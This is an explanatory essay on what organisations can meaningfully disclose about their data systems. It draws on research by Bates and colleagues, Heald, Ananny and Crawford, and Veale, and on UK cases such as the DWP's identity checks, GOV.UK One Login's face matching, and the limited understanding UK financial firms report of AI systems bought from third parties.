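# Socially meaningful transparency: what organisations can disclose about their data systems, and to whom

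## Why is technical documentation not enough to make a data system transparent?

An organisation is transparent when it gives outsiders enough information about what it does that they can judge it, challenge it or decide whether to deal with it. The idea is old. David Heald (2022) notes in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued for much the same thing under the name of "publicity", and freedom of information laws have since spread to most democracies. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have more recently asked for the same openness about how organisations collect, match and analyse data about people. Organisations usually respond with documents such as a privacy notice, a technical description or, occasionally, source code. These help some readers a lot, but most of the people whose data the systems use get little from them, and plainer wording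 would solve only part of the problem.

### One identity check, three readers

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people who have no job or low pay, and claimants must prove who they are. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes an online route in *How to verify your identity for Universal Credit* (2022), a public guide last revised in October 2025. A claimant supplies details from any two of a UK passport, a UK driving licence, recent tax returns and credit records. The department's staff manual, *Identity verification Guidance V21.0*, explains that the system then compares those details with "a variety of background sources". Under the manual's rules, the DWP pays no advance until it has verified the claimant's identity, which matters a great deal to someone with no money.

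A security specialist would want to know how often this check rejects a genuine claimant, how often it accepts an impostor, and whether either error rate varies with age or skin colour. A claimant with rent due wants to know which documents to provide, what happens if the check fails, and which number to call. A journalist would ask which companies see the data, what they earn from it, and who is responsible for mistakes.

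GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared sign-in for online services, has a detailed public record and lists Universal Credit among its future users. *GOV.UK One Login* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes a face check. The user takes a selfie and a short video, and software from the company iProov compares the face with the photo on an identity document and judges whether a live person is holding the phone. The record is fairly informative for specialists. It gives the type of model (a convolutional neural network), a false reject rate of 0.14%, a false accept rate of 0.021%, and no successful spoof in over 10,000 tests. But it gives a single false reject rate for everybody, although the tests covered several demographic groups. DSIT discloses almost nothing about the training data because iProov treats it as proprietary, and the department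 can only assume that the company used faces from different ethnic groups. Weaknesses in demographic testing may be common. An official report found gaps in such testing among British digital identity providers, according to McConvey (2026), in *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag*.

The record also contains what a claimant needs to know: someone who fails can try again, answer security questions or go to a Post Office. But the claimant would have to find this in one entry among fifty numbered fields. The record includes the supplier's name and company number for the journalist but no price, which Telecompaper's *iProov wins GBP 45 mln ID verification contract for One Login service* puts at up to £45 million over three years. A journalist might also estimate how many genuine users are refused. DSIT reports about 100,000 app checks a month, so a false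 reject rate of 0.14% would mean roughly 140 refusals a month, if the laboratory figure held up in poorly lit homes. DSIT reviews the real rate every quarter but does not include it in the record.

### Why "data-based system" and not "algorithm"

A data-based system is any organised use of data about people, whether or not it involves an algorithm. The term comes from Bates, Kennedy, Medina Perea and colleagues (2023), in *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, who chose it because every algorithmic system runs on data, but many socially important uses of data involve no real algorithm. When they looked for algorithmic processing at the DWP, they found very little, even in Confirm Your Identity, an online check used in more than 600,000 applications within about six months of its launch (DWP Digital, *Confirm Your Identity*, 2020).

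A description of the technology alone would miss some of what people might most want to know. In February 2026, GOV.UK One Login began asking users security questions drawn from DWP records, according to the Government Digital Service's *How GDS and DWP worked together to improve GOV.UK One Login* (2026). Somebody renewing a driving licence can now prove who they are by answering questions about the benefits they receive. The tax authority, HMRC, also exchanges data with One Login, under an agreement listed in the Digital Economy Act register's *Exchange of data between HMRC and GDS to support Identity Verification*. In both arrangements, one department's information about people is used for another department's purpose, which doesn't require a sophisticated model. A person could reasonably object to that, or welcome it, without caring how the matching works.

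### What datasheets and model cards are for

Specialists have worked to improve documentation, and two of their formats are well known. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet for datasets, borrowing the idea from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet giving its characteristics and tested limits. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short record that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended uses, the data used for training and evaluation, the measures of performance, ethical considerations and known caveats. Most usefully, it breaks performance down by group, so readers can see if a model with a good average result performs badly for, say, older women.

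Datasheets are for the people who make datasets and the people who build things with them. Model cards are intended for a wider readership, including policymakers and the people a model affects, but readers need some understanding of error rates and test sets to get much out of them. The claimant can still benefit indirectly, without knowing the documentation exists. For example, an engineer who learns from a datasheet that a dataset contains few photographs of people over seventy may decide against using it for pensioners. That is a good reason to write datasheets, but it doesn't make the finished system transparent to a pensioner. Neither format has a natural place for the rule about advances, because that rule is part of the benefit and not of any dataset or model.

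In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) make a similar but broader criticism of research on explaining AI. They argue that most of it is too technical for lay users, covers the inner workings of models but little of their context, and gives people no way to change anything. Clearer writing would fix only the first of these problems.

### When the explanation comes, and whether anyone can use it

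Datasheets, model cards and the One Login record all describe how something works in general. Bates and colleagues, following Heike Felzmann and co-authors, call this prospective transparency. Retrospective transparency explains a particular decision after a system has made it. (Heald's phrase "transparency in retrospect" has another meaning: reporting at intervals, as in annual accounts, instead of continuously.)

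An organisation can describe a system well in general but explain its individual decisions badly. DSIT has published a long description of its face check, but a user who fails it receives a negative result and some guidance on what to try next. If a member of staff handles the case, they also receive a code giving the reason for the failure, which the published record mentions as something for the decision-maker. The user may never learn whether the problem was poor lighting, an old passport photo or something about their face that the software handles poorly.

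Heald distinguishes between nominal and effective transparency. Transparency is nominal when an organisation complies, or appears to comply, with disclosure rules but obstacles to understanding keep the information from its audience. It is effective when an audience can obtain the information, understand it and use it. Heald draws the two as lines on a graph. They rise together at first, then nominal transparency keeps rising while effective transparency peaks and falls. He calls the gap between them the "transparency illusion". This gap can have ordinary causes. Organisations learn what the rules reward and become skilled at reporting in the approved way, and the volume of material can overwhelm the reader.

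His example comes from public finance. Britain scores well on international measures of fiscal transparency. For more than 25 years the Treasury said it used public-private partnerships because they gave better value for money. But in May 2018 the chief executive of the Civil Service told a parliamentary committee that the key motive was to keep liabilities off the government's balance sheet.

A smaller example came from the benefits system in November 2026, after a cyber attack. The DWP's notice of 27 November usefully told people that some services were offline as a precaution, that regular payments would continue, and that they should try again later if a service was unavailable. The charity Citizens Advice, in *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack*, told people to try to claim every day and write down when they had tried, because they could ask the DWP to backdate most claims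 to the first attempt. It also passed on the DWP's assurance that nobody would lose money for missing a task because of the attack. Claimants could act on this advice without knowing anything about the computer system, and doing so might gain them several days' benefit.

Easy reading doesn't guarantee effective transparency, though. In the *GOV.UK One Login privacy notice*, the government tells users in plain English that neither it nor iProov stores the selfie video. The technical record lists a 30-day storage period for facial images, biometric profiles and markers of estimated gender, age and race. Both can be true because the face match uses a still from the video. But a user who reads only the sentence about the video could easily conclude that no picture of them is kept after the check.

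### The argument of "Seeing without knowing"

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, doubt that an organisation has done its job once it finds the right audience and the right words, as Heald's test can hopefully be read to suggest. Calls for openness tend to assume that people who observe a system gain insight into it, that this insight gives them the knowledge to govern it, and that the system's owners therefore become accountable. Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations of this ideal, which together undermine every step of that reasoning.

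People can see the inside of a system without understanding it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the design and the code but could not say precisely where the fault lay. Ananny and Crawford draw on education research showing that people come to understand a complex thing by handling it, changing a part and watching what follows. They have little chance to do that with a document. The researcher danah boyd made a related point in remarks to a European Parliament round table in 2016, which Data & Society published as *Transparency ≠ Accountability*. The Heartbleed flaw, a security hole in software that protected hundreds of thousands of web servers, remained in public source code for over two years while thousands of expert programmers worked with it.

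Even if observers understand what they see, the system will change. Releasing the code and all the training and test data would give them only a snapshot, and a system that learns from new data may differ from it within days. Simpler systems change too. Since 2022 the DWP has stopped accepting tax credit details, payslips and P60 tax certificates in its online check, and has added driving licences. In October, McConvey (2026) reported in *UK adds open banking to GOV.UK One Login identity verification* that One Login is due to accept information verified by users' banks.

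Even an up-to-date understanding of a data system does not give people the power to change it. Exposure works on organisations that are vulnerable to shame or that someone else can punish. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness. If bad practices continue after they become widely known, the public may grow more cynical. The ideal of transparency also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide what it means for them, usually alone.

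Ananny and Crawford therefore want observers to look across a system as well as inside it. In their view, an algorithmic system consists of code and data together with the people, institutions and habits that give them effect, so nobody can hold the system to account by inspecting one component. The identity check shows why this is plausible. A failed check leaves someone without money for a week because of the rule on advances, which even a perfect reading of the software would not reveal.

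### How much of disclosure the argument rules out

*Seeing without knowing* is a theoretical paper that offers examples but does not test its claims. It can therefore show that the chain may break at any link, but not how often it does. Some of its arguments also apply more widely than others.

The gap between seeing and understanding is mainly an argument against releasing code and technical documents. In the Google case, the labels themselves revealed the failure, and error rates by skin colour would have exposed it without any code. Heartbleed shows only that publishing code doesn't guarantee scrutiny. Outsiders did eventually find the flaw, and the public code made that easier.

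The point about change also applies to non-technical disclosures, since a leaflet goes out of date just as a source file does. But it is an objection only to disclosures that an organisation makes once and never updates. The DWP's guide for claimants lists its revisions, which is an easy and decent remedy for a system with fixed rules, but would help less with one that retrains itself.

Only the argument about power applies to disclosure of every kind. Even the clearest letter doesn't help a claimant who has nobody to appeal to, and in most cases One Login relies on retries and other routes rather than formal appeals. Disclosure is therefore insufficient, but it is still necessary, because people cannot use the Post Office route if they have never heard of it. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom* that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience.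 Bates and colleagues also relay a more radical worry from Benedetta Brevini and Frank Pasquale, which a better account of the system cannot resolve: campaigners who ask for transparency when they could have asked for a ban, for instance in criminal sentencing, have already half accepted the system.

Looking across a system calls for more disclosure, including contracts, data-sharing agreements, the number of people refused and what happened to them. Information about the inside of the system still matters. Ananny and Crawford accept that accountability may require access to code, and nobody can tell whether a face check is fair to darker-skinned users without test results for each group. But looking across a system has no obvious stopping point. One Login alone involves iProov, a subcontractor, a separate company for checks at the Post Office, HMRC and the DWP. Somebody has to choose what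 to leave out, and an organisation that chooses by itself has an incentive to leave out what is awkward.

Bates and colleagues describe socially meaningful transparency as producing accounts of data-based systems that diverse publics find relevant and useful, and involving those publics in deciding what organisations disclose. It succeeds if the accounts help people, as a society and not only as individual users, to understand these systems and take part in democratic decisions about them.

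## Why is it hard to explain a data system accurately?

Bates and colleagues arrived at this idea by trying to write such accounts themselves for Living With Data, a research project that asked people what they thought of public bodies' uses of personal data. Few people can discuss a use of data they have never heard of, so the researchers first had to describe some real ones. They chose examples from welfare, media and health because public bodies increasingly shape everyday life through data and had attracted less attention than the big commercial platforms. The DWP and the BBC agreed to be partners. Even with their help, the researchers could not describe every part of the systems with confidence.

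### Six accounts of public systems

| System | Purpose | The team's main sources |
|---|---|---|
| BBC Box | A prototype that gathers data on what people watch and listen to, and lets them control who can use it for recommendations | Interviews and documents at the BBC |
| BBC Own It | A free app to help children who use their phones without an adult watching | Interviews and documents at the BBC |
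| Confirm Your Identity | The DWP's online identity check for Universal Credit | Interviews and documents at the DWP |
| Dynamic Trust Hub | A DWP project exploring other ways to verify identity, including possible security checks | Interviews and documents at the DWP |
| NHS COVID-19 Data Store | A national store of data for organisations coordinating the pandemic response | Public documents only |
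| NHS antibiotic prescribing project | Research that used NHS data | Earlier research by a team member, Itzelle Medina Perea |

The researchers interviewed data scientists, technical architects and project leads at the BBC and the DWP, and read published and internal documents. They borrowed techniques from Data Journeys, a method that Bates and two other researchers described in 2016. It involves following data from place to place and noting where it flows and where something obstructs it. For Confirm Your Identity, the trail led from the DWP to HMRC and several private organisations, including financial ones.

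Team members who knew information management and information science turned this material into a written description and a rough diagram. A colleague who was a data studies researcher and information designer then made the drawings. Staff at the BBC and the DWP checked the accounts of their own systems, and the project's advisory board also reviewed the accounts.

According to Living With Data, survey respondents answered questions based on the written accounts, while a researcher talked people in focus groups and interviews through the drawings. For each system, the researcher also mentioned one alleged benefit and one alleged harm, drawn from experts' opinions, since people can hardly weigh consequences they don't know about. Presenting one of each is a good way to start a conversation, but it makes the benefits and harms of every system look evenly balanced. The team accepts that accounts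 for use outside research should show benefits and harms in their real proportions.

Bates and colleagues do not believe anyone can write a neutral account of a data-based system, because the writer has to choose the words and decide what to emphasise. The Own It app, for example, appeared under three of their four discussion themes: ownership and control of data, sharing and re-use, and algorithmic processing. A parent who met the app under "control" might well form a different first impression from one who met it under "sharing", even if both saw the same drawing. The team still wanted to be as accurate as possible and tried to give enough detail to inform people without overwhelming them.

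### The partners chose the systems

Information asymmetry, the gap between what an organisation knows about its systems and what outsiders can find out, affected the project before anyone had written a word. The researchers asked their partners for systems that met four criteria:

1. the data is about users;
2. the organisation aims to use it to improve users' experiences, individually or collectively;
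3. some algorithmic processing takes place;
4. the use of the data could affect some groups of people differently from others, for instance through bias.

The researchers knew little about which systems the BBC and the DWP had, so they could not ask for any by name, and their contacts chose instead. The researchers had hoped for major systems that reached many people, but most of those they received were small and still in development.

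The researchers could not hold to their criterion about algorithms at the DWP. The only algorithmic processing they found there was a possible future feature for checking claimants' identities at login. The department told them not to expect much more, and said that even its own data scientists had trouble getting access to its data. This may well have been true, since a department that struggles to share data with its own analysts is unlikely to be running many sophisticated models on it. But the researchers had no list of the department's systems to check the statement against. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether an organisation has offered its least controversial systems or has nothing more interesting to offer.

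The systems looked mundane or "safe" at first glance, and Bates and colleagues think that concern about privacy, security or reputation may lead organisations to control access so that researchers see systems like these. They also give a more innocent explanation. Research ethics required all participants to consent, so the project depended on volunteers, who were enthusiasts. The BBC teams already blogged about their development work and cared about building in ethical safeguards. Staff who volunteered were therefore likely to be proud of their work, so outsiders can get a flattering sample even when nobody is hiding anything.

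The researchers did meet some caution. One partner, unnamed in the paper, discussed with them whether a report could describe a particular detail about a possible future use of data. The researchers thought this illustrated Frank Bannister and Regina Connolly's argument that organisations are often too careful with information they consider risky. The paper leaves out what the detail was and whether the team published it, so readers cannot judge whether the partner was being unreasonable. People can influence a future use much more easily than an existing one, which is a strong reason to tell them early. But a plan may never go ahead, and publishing it could alarm people needlessly.

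The researchers studied the NHS COVID-19 Data Store without a partner and needed nobody's permission. The data store was much larger than a prototype and mattered to almost everyone in the country. But they had only the published documents, which gave little detail about which companies could see people's health data. The news website openDemocracy drew up a lawsuit that forced the government to be clearer, but the researchers still found it difficult to establish how much access the companies had and how long it would last. They could therefore learn a lot about a system only when somebody else had chosen it.

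Having partners check the drafts has a similar drawback. DWP staff can correct mistakes about their system that no outsider would notice, but they also have an interest in how the system looks. The advisory board could give a more independent view, though it presumably knew less about the details.

### Plans, people and web pages that disagreed

The researchers worked during the pandemic, and some facts changed between the interviews and the checks. The DWP released Confirm Your Identity earlier than planned because lockdowns made an online identity check more urgent. A BBC informant said of one project, "The concrete plan is less concrete because of lockdown".

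The official description of the Data Store also kept changing. In April 2020, shortly after the government announced the store, NHSX, then the health service's technology unit, stated on its website that organisations would use the data only for COVID-19 purposes. By June, a new message allowed for future uses that would benefit the population, but did not make clear what these might be, when they might begin or under what conditions. A careful account from April would therefore have been wrong by June about how the data could be used, which is probably what patients cared about most. The description changed further over the next few months, and some of the pages no longer existed when the researchers went back to them for more detail.

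Within both the BBC and the DWP, the researchers also found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory descriptions of how a system might use data, in documents as well as interviews. For a prototype, this may only mean that nobody has decided yet, in which case more interviews will not settle the question. For a working system, at least one of the descriptions must be wrong or out of date. The team found inconsistent descriptions of some existing systems too, and thinks this happens because people know their own part of a system, staff and processes change, and developers update the software.

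Plans for a data system can leave a lot of room for interpretation. Slides from the DWP (2019) describe an "Intelligent Trust Hub" that would assess whether the department could trust the person, the online session and what the person was trying to do. It would use watchlists, machine learning, and data on the user's location, device and behaviour. This was probably an early version of the Dynamic Trust Hub, which has a similar name and purpose, but the slides do not confirm it. Living With Data describes the Dynamic Trust Hub much more mildly, as exploring "technology integration and possible security checks". Both descriptions could be fair, since an exploratory project can easily drop many of its original components. But a claimant would want to know whether the possible checks included their location, and even someone trying to describe the project honestly might not have been able to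 tell them.

The account of Confirm Your Identity had a further gap because the system involved other organisations. DWP staff were confident that the matching with HMRC and private organisations was secure, anonymous and legal, but they could not always explain what it looked like from the other organisations' side, which was outside their jobs. The researchers lacked the money and access to study each organisation separately during a pandemic, so they described the system from the DWP's point of view. As a result, even an accurate account of what DWP staff knew could leave out what happened to the data elsewhere.

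Kemper and Kolkman argued that complex algorithmic models are hard to make transparent for reasons like these, but Bates and colleagues found the same problems in systems with no hard-to-explain algorithms. For example, a simpler model would not have helped a DWP project lead describe a bank's side of an identity check.

### Greying through the black box

Engineers call a system a black box if outsiders can see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. People who call for transparency often want to open the box. The Living with Data team came to think that this was often unrealistic, and adopted the more modest aim of showing what it could and making the remaining uncertainty visible, which it calls "greying through". In the drawing of the Data Store, the designer blurred parts that the team was unsure about, and the drawing highlighted the risks of not knowing who had access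 to the data or for how long.

Blurring the uncertain parts of a diagram is more honest than drawing a crisp arrow based on a guess, and it gives readers something to ask about. However, a blur does not show why the information is missing. The organisation may not have decided what to do, or may know and refuse to say. A supplier may know something that the organisation does not, or the researchers may have run out of time. Readers would want to respond differently in each case. For example, they could try to influence an undecided plan, but might need a freedom of information request to obtain something the organisation is withholding. Labelling each blur with the reason for it would help.

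How readers judge a vague explanation also depends on who publishes it. Outside researchers have a good excuse for not knowing how long a company can keep health records, but the public body that signed the contract should know. If it left the same detail unclear, readers could reasonably suspect it of evasion.

### The labour behind a simple drawing

The team found this work slow and demanding. It needed expertise in information management, information science, data visualisation and critical data studies, a field that examines the power relations and social effects around data. The specialists stopped to define technical terms for one another, cleared up misunderstandings about how particular processes worked, argued over which details mattered, and sometimes went back to the BBC or the DWP for clarification.

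They also had to follow public debates about each system well enough to describe its possible benefits and harms, which interviews with engineers would not have covered. The effects on society were often uncertain, partly because it is hard to show that a system caused a particular outcome when outsiders cannot see how it works.

Writing in plain language also took work, because the technically accurate term was not always the most accessible one. Replacing it can introduce an error or produce a true but misleading sentence, like the one about the selfie video in the GOV.UK One Login privacy notice. To notice such a problem, someone has to understand both the process and the likely reader. The Living with Data team was fortunate that its designer was also a data researcher.

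The team later turned the drawings into animations, which needed more people and more money. Living With Data's *How is data used on BBC Box?* credits Lulu Pinney for the visualisation and voice-over, the research team for the script, an animation studio and a project manager. The project had a Nuffield Foundation grant, but the animations needed separate funding from the University of Sheffield. Meanwhile, at least one of the systems had apparently ended. Living With Data's *How is data used on BBC Own It?* describes the children's app entirely in the past tense. The animation can still teach people how such an app handles data, but it comes too late to help parents decide whether to install this one.

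Bates and colleagues do not report how many hours an account took or what it cost, so an organisation could not use their work to draw up a budget. An organisation might well need less time than the researchers did, because its staff would not have to spend weeks negotiating access and could reuse definitions and a house style from one account to the next. But staff would probably find it harder than the researchers did to describe the system's possible harms. The researchers' proposals include a commitment to provide the necessary resources.

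### How far six cases reach

The six systems show that these difficulties can arise even with cooperative partners, a skilled team and fairly simple technology. We cannot tell from them how common the difficulties are, because the systems were not chosen at random. A single research team also gathered the material, wrote the accounts and reflected on its own experience, so a second team might have struggled with different things.

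The selection probably distorts the evidence in more than one direction. Organisations that welcome researchers are likely to be more open than most, so the project may underestimate how much others would withhold. But prototypes change more than established systems do, and 2020 was an exceptionally unsettled year. A benefits database that has run in much the same way for a decade should be easier to describe, although this may be harder if the people who built it have left.

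There is even less evidence about companies. Bates and colleagues expect other outsiders to meet similar difficulties when they work with organisations, but they studied only UK public bodies and leave the private sector to further research. Outsiders generally have fewer ways to put pressure on a company. Freedom of information law covers public authorities but generally not private firms, and a contract may require a company to keep a supplier's information secret. The team's experience also doesn't show whether an organisation's own staff could write an accurate account if they wanted to. To find out, one has to ask the people who build and run these systems.

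### What people inside organisations can explain

For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people about public-sector machine learning, in which software learns patterns from past data. Most were public servants or contractors who built models or managed projects. They worked in five OECD countries across three continents, excluding the United States, in areas such as policing, taxation, child protection and prisons. Veale struggled to find the projects because none of the public bodies seemed to keep a reliable central register. He traced the projects through news databases, reports, freedom of information requests and personal recommendations.

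Some modellers worked hard to keep their systems explainable. Those at two tax agencies could build neural networks but often chose simpler methods because their colleagues wanted to know how a model reached its results. A contractor working on a knife-crime risk score for gang members cut the number of variables from 18,000 to 200, then 20, then 8. The contractor had agreed a target accuracy of about 75% with the police beforehand, so there was no temptation to add complexity to gain another percentage point. A non-specialist can read and dispute a list of eight factors. These modellers were mainly thinking of colleagues, though one tax analyst also found it useful to be able to explain a decision to a taxpayer or a tribunal.

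Even a simple model may be only part of the system. In one national project, software produced maps of where crime was likely, and local intelligence officers then corrected them using information the software didn't have. An officer might point out that the local government had just changed all the locks in a building with a high predicted risk of burglary. When other precincts adopted the software, they did not always adopt this routine, and sometimes gave the job to someone without the right qualifications. An account based on the first precinct would have been wrong about the others, although they all used the same program.

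A system's effect also depends on how staff respond to its output. In one country, police motorcyclists liked being sent from one high-risk area to the next, but helicopter pilots disliked having a computer tell them to turn left. In a justice ministry that used machine learning to allocate prison courses, a modeller worried that staff might follow the system only when its output matched their intuition. The ministry could truthfully state publicly that its software supports decisions about courses, but it would have to study what its staff do to find out how much difference the software makes.

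A regional police department tried to predict where human trafficking would occur. It had hardly any reports of trafficking until a tip-off led officers to look into car washes. The model then learned from the new cases and began to predict trafficking at car washes. The modeller said, "we've essentially produced models that tell us where car washes are". A public account that described this as a model of trafficking risk would have been badly misleading. The modeller understood the problem but found it hard to explain to more senior people, who usually approve what an organisation publishes.

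Organisations sometimes deliberately withhold information about a system from their own staff. One tax agency told its auditors what a model was designed to predict and which businesses it covered, but not which indicators had raised a particular business's score. It feared that auditors would start investigating according to the indicators instead of the model's results. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that an auditor could not have fully explained to a business owner why they had been selected. Veale notes that most of the worries about such behaviour were precautionary and did not come from experience with systems in use.

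Veale presents the interviews as an illustration of the variety in this field, not as a representative survey. Because the conversations were sensitive, he did not record them but wrote up his notes immediately afterwards, so the quotations depend on those notes. He changed some terms to make the projects harder to identify, which also makes the informants' claims harder to check. The interviews took place in late 2016 and cannot show how common these practices are now.

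The age of Veale's interviews matters most when considering suppliers. None of his informants raised trade secrets as an obstacle. Many of their organisations had built their own systems, worked with academics, or paid consultants while keeping the intellectual property. An organisation that rents a model from a technology company is in a weaker position to explain it.

### Systems bought from a supplier

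The best recent figures come from finance, where firms have to answer to regulators for the systems they use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the fourth survey on the subject, conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% claimed it for systems from third parties. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contractual arrangements.

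A lender that buys its credit model from a supplier may be unable to explain it to customers, even if it sincerely wants to. It could repeat what the supplier had said, but would have limited ways to check it. Some firms regard this as a problem. 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on their use of third-party AI, and 54% had difficulty applying their usual principles for managing model risk to vendors' models.

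The gap matters more as firms buy more of their important systems. Suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026. Among the systems that firms classed as highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. Some of this increase may come from changes in who answered and what the survey covered, and the regulators warn that these changes make it difficult to compare years directly. The difference between 24% and 77% comes from a single survey, so it does not have this problem.

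The survey of financial firms has other limitations. Firms rated their own knowledge, and what one firm called "deep" another might call "adequate". According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and only 105 completed the full survey. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participants, not the whole industry. The survey is also limited to AI, so it leaves out many other data-based systems, and it does not cover hospitals, councils or shops. Financial firms have unusually strong reasons to understand their systems, since regulators can punish them for failures. Less regulated organisations may well know less about what they buy, but the survey provides no evidence of that.

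Even a firm that built its own system can have an outdated understanding of it. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring, and a similar share carried out periodic reviews. A firm that understood its model at release but has not checked it since may describe it inaccurately in good faith.

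The earlier survey found much the same weakness with a different question. In 2024, according to Tech Monitor, 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, while 34% claimed a complete one. Firms that relied on third parties were the least familiar with their systems. The FCA then discussed technology risks with around 140 firms during 2025 and, according to MLex (2026), concluded that firms find it a "challenge" to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fit their own risk frameworks.

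Buyers can try to obtain the missing information through their contracts, but this is slow. Firms at round tables held by the Bank of England (2026) complained that inconsistent familiarity with the rules financial firms must follow slowed negotiations. Some expected the market to settle on minimum standards eventually. Several suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology companies together to agree on them sooner. Some also warned that switching suppliers may become harder as firms build AI models into agents, software that carries out tasks across the business. A firm that cannot easily leave its supplier has less bargaining power when it asks how the model works.

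## What does socially meaningful transparency ask of organisations?

A better contract would help a buyer understand its supplier's system, but the buyer could still keep that knowledge to itself. Bates and colleagues make seven proposals for getting such information to the public and giving the public a say in what organisations disclose. They based the proposals on earlier research and their own difficulties in describing public systems, but did not test them. The proposals are general, so the first steps in this table are only examples of what an organisation might do.

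| Proposal | A possible first step | Who else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce information asymmetry | List every organised use of data about people, including planned ones | Legislators, to make lists compulsory and strengthen rights to information |
| Decide jointly what to disclose | Show the list to outside groups and ask what they want to know | Researchers, journalists, representatives of the public |
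| Show social effects, including harms | Write down who could lose out and how anyone would notice | People who study the harms or have suffered them |
| Avoid saying too much or too little | Give a draft to someone outside the team and ask what they learned from it | Nobody except a few test readers |
| Admit uncertainty | Mark each statement as current practice, a plan or unknown | Nobody, unless a supplier has the missing facts |
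| Disclose at several stages | Publish a note about a project before buying or building anything | Nobody |
| Pay for the work | Put staff hours and a design budget into the project plan | Whoever controls the budget |

### From a list to a budget

Outsiders cannot ask about a system they have never heard of, so a list of systems is a sensible place to start. Bates and colleagues want the law to require organisations to list the data systems they use and are developing, and to give outsiders stronger rights to information about them. In 2018 a parliamentary committee recommended publishing a similar list, covering algorithms with significant impacts in central government. Some governments and cities now have such lists. Bates and colleagues would also include systems that involve no algorithm, and they see value in requiring the same of private companies.

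The DWP could draw up a list of its data systems without waiting for Parliament. At first, it would need only one line per system, giving its name, purpose, data and a contact for questions. This would take much less work than a full account of every system, and would help outsiders choose the few that deserve one. But voluntary lists are likely to leave out whatever is embarrassing. Simpson, Ermovick and Sloane (2025), in *Human Resource Management and AI*, cite research on public databases of medical AI tools, which cover only the developers that choose to take part.

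Bates and colleagues want this information to reach non-commercial outsiders, such as researchers, journalists, politicians and service users. They warn that companies can exploit what organisations disclose, but do not explain how to stop companies from reading a public list. Stopping them is probably impossible, so an organisation would have to consider commercial readers when deciding how much detail to publish.

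To decide jointly what to disclose, an organisation has to involve the public before it writes a leaflet, not just invite comments on the finished version. A department deciding alone might explain at length how securely it matches data, when claimants mainly want to know how many of them it wrongly turns away. Bates and colleagues want representatives of the public to take part so that powerful organisations do not make these decisions alone. An organisation can start this without a new law, but it needs outsiders who know enough to disagree with it.

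Socially meaningful transparency also needs outsiders to help describe a system's effects on society. Staff can start with complaints and appeals, which already record some of the harm, but these miss people who gave up without complaining. Advice charities may know more about those people. The effects also change as more people use the system or another department finds a new use for it, so the organisation would have to update its description from time to time.

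An organisation can describe its data collection in detail without properly explaining its purpose. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency you can trust*, found that Google's privacy policy was highly specific about the types of data the company collected but gave little reason for using them beyond improving the user's experience. Bates and colleagues also cite Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who argue that companies use jargon and diversion to cultivate "digital resignation", a feeling that there is no point in trying to control one's data. Shortening a notice will not help if it leaves out why the organisation uses the data.

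Admitting uncertainty costs little money but may take some courage. Bates and colleagues believe that few data systems settle completely, because people keep finding new uses for them and disagreeing about what they are for. An honest account might therefore include a sentence such as "we have not decided how long to keep this data". A lawyer or press officer may want to delete it, but leaving it out would make readers suspicious.

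Organisations usually tell people about a data system in a privacy policy or on a consent screen, when it is too late for them to influence the design. Ananny and Crawford pointed to a better model in the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires public involvement at the start of projects that may affect the environment. Organisations could do something similar for data projects, such as publishing a one-page notice before they sign a contract and another when a pilot ends.

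All of this requires money and staff time. Bates and colleagues add that deciding which resources to provide and how to value them is a political choice. For example, an organisation might pay consultants to write an account but expect a claimants' group to review it for free. The group would then probably have less influence on the result.

An organisation needs no one's permission to write clearly, admit uncertainty, publish early and pay for the work. These are worthwhile improvements, but the organisation still decides what the public learns. It could do all four and describe only its least controversial systems. Requiring lists by law and sharing decisions with outsiders would make this harder, and organisations will probably like these proposals least.

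### What "socially" adds to "meaningful"

Researchers had already used the phrase "meaningful transparency" in two main ways. Some asked what kinds of information to publish, and wanted to add details such as an algorithm's performance and the origin of its training data. Others asked whether the information suited a particular audience and purpose. In the second sense, a disclosure is meaningful if its recipients can understand it, use it and act differently as a result.

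Bates and colleagues think both readings focus too much on individual users and too little on the public's decisions about how organisations may use data. GOV.UK One Login's security questions about benefits illustrate this. An individual user needs to know that they will be asked these questions, and how to prove their identity if they can't answer them. The public also needs to know who approved this use of benefit records, whether health records could be next, and how to object. Parliament and the press could hardly debate the policy without this information, even though individuals don't need it to use the service.

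Better information is also of limited use to people who have no alternative. Murray-Rust and colleagues quote the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who wrote that "transparency has limited consequences when the choice is nil". People who need Universal Credit cannot claim it from another department. Customers of private companies may not have much more choice. Felzmann and colleagues point out that someone whose devices mostly come from one company may be unable to refuse one part of the system without impairing the rest.

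But the social reading is harder to put into practice. An organisation can test whether ten claimants understand a letter, but it would struggle to show that a disclosure had improved democratic debate, and Bates and colleagues do not suggest a way to measure this. An organisation that addresses society at large may also neglect the person with rent due. However, Bates and colleagues' proposals on clarity and uncertainty build on the older, individual readings, so they presumably want organisations to serve both.

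### Disclosure as part of a relationship

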